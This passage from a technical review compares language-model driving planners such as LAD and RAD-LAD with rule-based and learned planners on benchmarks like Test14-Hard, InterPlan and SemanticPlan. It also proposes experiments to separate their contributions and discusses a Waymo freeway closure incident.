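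Some of the learned drivers were also undertrained. Training the DQN for 50,000 steps instead of 20,000 raised its success rate on the ordinary motorway from 63% to 89%, a larger gain than most systems get from adding a language model. Zeng and colleagues trained PPO for 90,000 steps, and it crashed after an average of only 10.9 seconds on a four-lane road. GRAD completed 69% of its 30-second runs at the same nominal density, so it must have averaged at least 20 seconds. The speed settings differed, and Zeng and colleagues' car could not go below 20 m/s, but their PPO result is still a poor measure of what reinforcement learning can do.

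Zeng and colleagues' decision tree outlasted DiLu, which is also evidence that a language model does not have to reason about each scene as it drives. Driving knowledge may have helped in writing the tree, but ordinary if–then rules were enough to apply that knowledge.

Exact simulator data makes all of these drivers look better than they would on a real road. It does not obviously favour the language models over reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning drivers also received exact positions and speeds. Tree search would probably benefit most, because it also has to predict how every other car will respond.

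### How to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would vary only the source of the decisions, giving every driver the same information, choice of actions and low-level controller. The DQN would have a penalty for collisions and train on a range of traffic densities until it stopped improving. Testing IDM with a lane-change rule and a program that drives slowly would show how much of the success is possible without knowledge or learning.

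The most informative addition would be a tree search guided by a language model. *PriorZero* (2026), which is not about driving, describes a suitable method. It uses the language model's preferences only at the root of the tree, where the current action is chosen, and simulates futures with a learned model of the environment. This would also save time in a car, because calling a language model for each of 2,000 simulated futures would take 86 seconds even at 43 milliseconds per call, the shortest delay measured for LAD.

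The same search could then run with four different priors: one from the language model, one from a trained network, one that treats all actions alike, and one that uses the language model's answers from unrelated scenes. If the language model's prior did no better than the one from unrelated scenes, its benefit would come from a general preference for certain actions, such as slowing down. If the language model's prior did better than the trained network's only on unfamiliar roads, that would support the claim about transfer.

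To isolate commonsense, the test should include pairs of scenes with identical positions and speeds but different meanings. For example, a stationary truck ahead could be waiting in a queue in one scene and broken down in the other, with its driver placing a warning triangle on the road. A driving agent that receives only positions and speeds has to treat both scenes alike, so the DQN and the search should also be tested with a simple label, such as "broken down", added to their input. If they then do as well as the language model, its contribution is to recognize the situation, and a classifier might do that with less computation.

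Finally, the researchers would have to compare collision rates at similar average speeds and over many more runs than most of these studies used. It takes about 300 runs per driver to distinguish a 70% success rate from 80% with the usual statistical reliability.

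## Results against strong rule-based planners

DQN and GRAD are weak baselines compared with PDM-Closed, which scores above 92 out of 100 on ordinary nuPlan scenes. In March 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared their language planner LAD with PDM-Closed and with RAD, their own extension of PDM-Closed. RAD, which uses no language model, scored 30 points higher than PDM-Closed on InterPlan. Hallgarten and colleagues had gained 11 points on the same test in 2024 by adding a language model.

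### Why these tests are harder

In highway-env, a driver only picks a meta-action on a road without junctions, whereas a nuPlan planner must output an exact trajectory on a real street map with junctions, signals and pedestrians. The nuPlan score also depends on more than avoiding collisions.

Most nuPlan scenes are easy. Hallgarten and colleagues searched the Val14 set for hard ones and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty-eight of these were simulation faults, such as a car that was off the road at the start or an IDM car that ran a red light. In another 13, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions with pedestrians or at merges. None of the 51 required the ego vehicle to negotiate a lane change.

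In the InterPlan benchmark, the ego vehicle scores zero for a scene if it stays stuck behind an obstacle. In the lane-change scenes, some surrounding cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle starts to enter their lane, while others react only once it is fully in the lane.

PDM-Closed's score of 42 on InterPlan is less impressive than it looks. In each of the three lane-change categories, it scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably, even though it never reached the target lane. Those categories contributed 23 of its 42 points.

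Cheng, Chen and colleagues created Test14-Hard in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 lowest-scoring scenes of each type. The usual version has 272 scenes, according to *CoPlanner* (2025).

This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, since it leaves out the scenes that PDM-Closed handled best. It also favours modified versions of PDM-Closed, because if a change fixes some failures and causes new ones elsewhere, these scenes will mostly show the fixes. But the scenes are hard for other planners too. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 91.6 on randomly chosen scenes to 75.2 on the hard ones, and the score of PlanTF, Cheng and colleagues' learned planner, fell further, from 80.6 to 61.7.

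### What RAD adds

PDM-Closed computes its candidate paths once, at the start of a scene, so they still follow the original line if something later blocks the lane or pushes the car off its path. RAD searches the map again at every step, starting from the car's current position.

RAD also adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic. With one neighbouring lane on each side of the car's own, PDM-Closed's sideways positions and speeds would give RAD 45 candidates instead of 15. RAD then adds a list of typical trajectories, such as swerves, which Ghosh and colleagues obtained by grouping recorded human drives. It therefore relies on driving data, although it contains no trained network.

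The scoring changes as well. Written as a score to maximise, RAD's objective for a candidate $\pi$ is

$$S_{\text{RAD}}(\pi)=S_{\text{PDM}}(\pi)-w\,\lVert p_\pi-g\rVert$$

where $p_\pi$ is the car's position at the end of the candidate, $g$ is the destination and $w$ is a weight. Suppose waiting behind a parked van leaves the car 80 metres from its destination, and passing the van leaves it 60 metres away. With $w$ = 0.01 per metre, passing gains 0.2, which is enough to outweigh a small loss of comfort.

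Finally, when RAD detects that the way is blocked, it lowers the penalties for driving in the wrong direction and for leaving the drivable area. This lets it use the oncoming lane to get past.

Ghosh and colleagues tested these changes on scenes outside the two main tests. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, replanning raised the score from 92.75 to 93.92, the typical trajectories raised it to 94.40, and the neighbouring lanes raised it to 94.51. On a set of InterPlan scenes, the goal term raised the score from 84.31 to 90.22, and relaxing the rules raised it to 92.99.

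Neither experiment shows what lane changes contribute on difficult roads, because the first used scenes that rarely need them and the second started with a planner that could already make them. Ghosh and colleagues plausibly attribute RAD's lead on Test14-Hard to lane changes and replanning, but they did not measure their effects separately there.

### The scores

The comparison should also include several recent planners that don't use a language model. Diffusion Planner learns from recorded drives to turn random noise into a trajectory. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents an improved planner of this kind. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) guides the process with a map of where other road users are likely to be. All Test14-Hard scores below are for reactive traffic.

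| Planner | Language model | Test14-Hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | No | 62.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | No | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD | No | 80.5 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | No | 69.2 | 25 |
| ExecDiffuser | No | 74.6 | 38 |
| G2DP, current positions only | No | 77.6 | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | No | 82.0 | – |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | Yes | – | 53 |
| LAD | Yes | 70.8 | 40 |
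| RAD-LAD | Yes | 81.4 | 74 |

LAD scored slightly higher than the learned planners that Ghosh and colleagues compared it with. It scored lower than PDM-Closed on both tests, including the one built from PDM-Closed's failures. G2DP has since beaten LAD by almost seven points on Test14-Hard. On InterPlan, LAD leads ExecDiffuser by less than two points, and each of the 80 scenes is worth 1.25 points.

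The table omits G2DP's InterPlan score because Yu and colleagues used a set of 335 scenes instead of the original 80. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also used the larger set. Diffusion Planner scores 52.9 on the larger set and only 25 on the original, so G2DP's 62.6 can't be compared with RAD's 72.

RAD-LAD adds LAD's trajectory and slightly shifted copies of it to RAD's candidates, and a rule-based scorer picks the best. This raised RAD's score by 0.8 points on Test14-Hard and by 2 on InterPlan. Ghosh and colleagues take the larger gain on InterPlan as a sign that language helps most in scenes that need interpretation. But that gain could come from just two scenes, and any learned planner might have supplied a trajectory that RAD lacked. They didn't test RAD with a version of LAD that had no language training.

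Some evidence suggests that a planner can score about as well as RAD-LAD without using a language model. *SAH-Drive* (2025) combines PDM-Closed with learned planners that don't use one. Adding PDM-Closed to PlanTF raised its Test14-Hard score from 61 to about 82, about the same as RAD-LAD's.

On Val14, which represents normal driving, RAD scored 92.3, PDM-Closed 92.1 and LAD 78.4. The reinforcement-learning planner in *CaRL* (2025) scored 90.6, so it also outscored LAD.

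Ghosh and colleagues also compare the planners with human drivers on Test14-Hard, where RAD scores 5.4 points below the human score of 85.96 and PDM-Closed scores 10.8 points below it. However, the human score comes from recorded traffic and the planners' scores from reactive traffic. When Cheng and colleagues replayed the human drives in reactive traffic, the drives scored only 68.8, below both planners. That lower score is a poor measure of human skill, because a replayed car can't respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.

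The ranking of planners also depends on how traffic is simulated. In *nuPlan-R*, where learned drivers replace the IDM cars, PDM-Closed's score on Test14-Hard falls from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF's rises from 60.3 to 73.4 and Diffusion Planner's from 68.8 to 75.7. PDM-Closed still scores highest on randomly chosen scenes. RAD relies on the same IDM-based candidates as PDM-Closed, so it might also score lower with more realistic drivers.

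### Where LAD's points came from

Ghosh and colleagues built LAD from PlanTF in steps and measured each version on Test14-Hard:

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.61 | |
| With 128 moving road users as input, up from 32 | 59.73 | −1.88 |
| With static objects as input | 68.49 | +8.76 |
| With a plan marker and a fixed list of trajectories | 68.90 | +0.41 |
| With a language model trained on general driving questions | 69.75 | +0.85 |
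| With text about the car's current action | 70.77 | +1.02 |

Adding static objects such as barriers and cones to the planner's input raised the score by 8.8 points. PlanTF had been driving without any information about them, and commonsense cannot help a planner steer around a barrier that is missing from its input. The two language steps together added 1.9 points, about as much as the planner had lost when more distant road users were added to its input. Over 272 scenes, a gain of 1.9 points is equivalent to turning five complete failures into perfect runs.

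Some of those 1.9 points may not come from language. The first language step added a pretrained network with 0.6 billion parameters along with the question-and-answer training, so the extra network could account for part of the 0.85 points. In Chen and colleagues' AsyncDriver experiment, a network without language training still gave about half the benefit of Llama2.

The text in the second step is the same fixed sentence that LAD can write while driving. It names the type of scene and the meta-action, two labels that programs derived from the recorded motion. The labels may help the network organise what it learns, but they contain no information about why people on the road behave as they do.

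For the richer general driving questions, Qwen2.5-32B wrote 1.2 million question-answer pairs about yielding, priority and other drivers' behaviour. It was told to use only facts in the supplied descriptions, or conclusions that follow from them, and otherwise to answer "Unknown". This is a sensible way to avoid invented objects, but it also excludes much of the outside knowledge that researchers had hoped language models would bring.

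Changing the controller that follows LAD's trajectory had a larger effect than the language training. A more accurate controller raised LAD's score on Val14 from 78.4 to 82.5. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar problem with human drives on Test14-Hard, which scored 91.6 in recorded traffic when the car followed the recorded path perfectly and 86.0 with nuPlan's standard controller. A planner loses points if it doesn't allow for how the vehicle will actually move, even if it interprets the scene correctly.

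### Geometric and semantic difficulty

Ghosh and colleagues divide hard scenes into geometrically and semantically difficult ones. In a geometrically difficult scene, the car has to find a path, for example around vehicles blocking a pick-up zone. In a semantically difficult scene, it has to understand the situation, such as who will give way at a crowded junction where priority is unclear. They conclude from RAD's results that much of the difficulty in current benchmarks is geometric.

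Results on InterPlan support this conclusion. Hallgarten and colleagues expected accident sites to require reasoning, because a driver must realize that the crashed cars will not drive away. RAD does not represent accidents, but it can detect a blocked lane and look for a way around it. The lane-change and jaywalker scenes make up half the test, so they can account for at most 50 of RAD's 72 points. At least 22 must come from scenes with obstacles, where PDM-Closed earned about 13.

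A planner also needs less understanding of a scene to score well on InterPlan, because passing is eventually correct in every obstacle scene and waiting forever scores zero. A planner that treated a queue at a red light as an obstacle to pass would be dangerous on a real road, but the obstacle scenes contain no such queues, so they would not expose this mistake. The harder set in *World Models as Adversaries* is unlikely to fill this gap, because it applies eight templates of the same general kinds to ten base scenes.

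The language planners in Hallgarten and colleagues' own study show where commonsense did and didn't help. Once per second, a language model chose whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake or wait, and PDM-Closed carried out the choice. A program had already removed options that the road did not allow. These are some of the results:

| Planner | Overall | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Reached target lane | No collision in lane-change scenes |
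|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 52% | 80% |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | 53 | 27 | 20 | 48 | 43% | 87% |
| PDM-Closed with Llama-13B | 48 | 36 | 10 | 48 | 43% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed with GPT-3.5 | 40 | 52 | 0 | 48 | 47% | 77% |

The gains came mainly from manoeuvres that PDM-Closed lacked. MOBIL, a simple formula, reached the target lane more often than any of the language models, but had more collisions than the two Llama versions. In the jaywalker scenes, where a person might guess that someone at a bus stop will step into the road, none of the three language models improved on PDM-Closed's score of 48.

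These models are old, and a newer one would probably choose better. But InterPlan would still mostly test whether it can get past obstacles, which RAD already does. To measure the value of understanding, a benchmark needs scenes where a planner that misreads the situation goes wrong even with every manoeuvre available.

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on SemanticPlan, a benchmark built on nuPlan with over 230 scenes of more than 50 types. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, controls the other road users, each of which has a written role. Some scenes test only whether the car makes progress without crashing. On these, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0.644 out of 1 and a close relative of it scored 0.651. PLUTO, the best of the planners that were purely learned or learned and then refined, scored 0.616.

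In the semantic scenes, the car may have to obey a police officer, stay out of a particular area or decide whether to honk. Gu and colleagues tested IDM alone and with Qwen3.6-27B as an adviser. One version of the adviser could order lane changes and honking, and another could also order a stop.

| Planner | Overall | Progress, general scenes | Penalty, general scenes | Progress, horn scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
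| IDM | 0.353 | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.499 |
| IDM with adviser | 0.389 | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.562 |
| IDM with adviser that can stop | 0.309 | 0.395 | 0.146 | 0.335 |

(The penalty is for breaking the rule specific to the scene, so lower is better.)

The first adviser improved the overall score by about 10%, partly by using the horn, but barely reduced the number or severity of rule violations. The second adviser cut the penalty by three-quarters, so the language model may well have recognized many of the situations. But progress fell by a third, and the overall score fell below that of plain IDM. A program that stopped for every unusual event might have had similar results, but Gu and colleagues did not report results for one.

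The test may also make road users' behavior easier to understand than it is on the road. The planner receives a short text about what each person is doing, such as "waving to stop a car", so it doesn't have to recognize the gesture. The same language model simulates the other road users and gives the advice, which may help it interpret their behavior. Gu and colleagues also removed cases that depend on appearance, including potholes, small debris and snow-covered roads, because the simulator could not represent them well.

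SemanticPlan contains the right kind of difficulty, but it doesn't yet show how much a language model would add to a strong planner. IDM can't change lanes on its own, so the adviser again supplied a missing manoeuvre as well as knowledge. Testing RAD with and without an adviser on the semantic scenes would tell us more. For camera-based systems, *SteerVLA* (2026) selects 11 kinds of long-tail scene from Bench2Drive, including yielding to an emergency vehicle.

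### The Waymo freeway closure

A recent case on real roads depended more on understanding what a scene meant than on finding a clear path. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them.

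The road inside a closure, or ahead of a patrol car holding back traffic, can be wide, smooth and empty, so a planner that looks only for free space might prefer it to a crowded lane. The driver has to know that the cones or the patrol car mean "do not enter". Fu and colleagues' 2023 example of traffic cones on a truck requires the same sort of knowledge.

A language model might not have kept the cars out. The fault could have been in the cone detection, the map or the planner, and a language model can also misread a scene or fail to act on what it has written. A simple rule that treats a line of cones as a wall might be enough for many closures, though it would need exceptions where workers direct traffic between the cones.

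Waymo says its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that the company's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

That figure is compatible with the freeway ban. The analysis ended before the November incidents, and it counts injuries, whereas Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car can drive into a closure and put road workers at risk without changing the injury statistics. A planner that understood every closure could also have a poor crash record if it judged distances badly.

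### What grounded planners still do better

Classical planners have their clearest advantage in keeping a precise distance from obstacles. Gu and colleagues had a language model control simulated cars in three ways. The cars scored 0.285 out of 1 for avoiding collisions when the model wrote waypoints, 0.507 when it set acceleration and steering, and 0.905 when it chose a manoeuvre and a conventional route planner worked out the motion. Their scores for staying on the road rose in the same order, from 0.442 to 0.697 and 0.956. Hallgarten and colleagues had found similarly poor results with GPT-Driver's method. After fine-tuning on 600 nuPlan scenes, their language models scored only 16 to 22 on InterPlan and planned to drive straight ahead.

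G2DP shows how a planner can calculate clearance in detail, even if a neural network produces the trajectory. A second network divides the surroundings into squares 25 cm wide and predicts the probability $O$ that each one will be occupied at each tenth of a second. The cost of a square is

$$\psi=0.95\,O+0.05\,R$$

where $R$ is lower for squares ahead on the route. The car covers about 190 squares, and G2DP takes the average of the 15 with the highest cost. If 15 squares under one corner of the car have a cost of 0.8 and the rest have none, the result is 0.8. An average over the whole car would be only 0.06 and could hide the danger.

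The program adds up these costs over three seconds and shifts the trajectory to reduce the total. On Test14-Hard with recorded traffic, this raised the collision-avoidance score from 89.2 to 92.8 and the time-to-collision score from 80.9 to 85.8. Yu and colleagues used the same trajectory network with and without the guidance, so the gain comes from the geometric guidance.

Comfort depends on how a planner uses geometry. The guidance lowered G2DP's comfort score slightly, from 93.4 to 91.9. When Yu and colleagues replaced the grid with distances to individual objects, comfort fell to 83.3, probably because the car made more abrupt corrections. Controllers with explicit limits have a more reliable comfort advantage over language models that plan motion directly. In Long and colleagues' tests, the language model that did so called for far harsher braking than any version with an MPC.

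PDM-Closed and RAD are also repeatable, since they apply the same formulas every time. An engineer can replay a failure and get the same plan. Hallgarten and colleagues often saw their language models alternate between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic until the car was stuck behind the obstacle. The models' decisions also sometimes contradicted their own analysis of the scene. LAD avoids part of this problem when it writes no reasoning, but a small change in the scene could still change its choice unpredictably.

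Engineers can also find out why a rule-based planner fails. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored 48 with jaywalkers, while plain IDM scored 66. They traced this partly to PDM-Closed's collision check, which covers only the next two seconds. In two scenes, the pedestrian came within that range too late for the car to stop. Ghosh and colleagues traced another weakness to a single line of code that makes PDM-Closed create new paths only at the first step of a scene. Above that line was a comment about the need to find other conditions for replanning.

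*AGENTS-LLM* (2025) explains that PDM-Closed brakes and stays where it is when every candidate trajectory breaks a rule. This behaviour can be bad, but it is predictable, so an engineer can know about it before the car is on the road and decide what the car should do instead.
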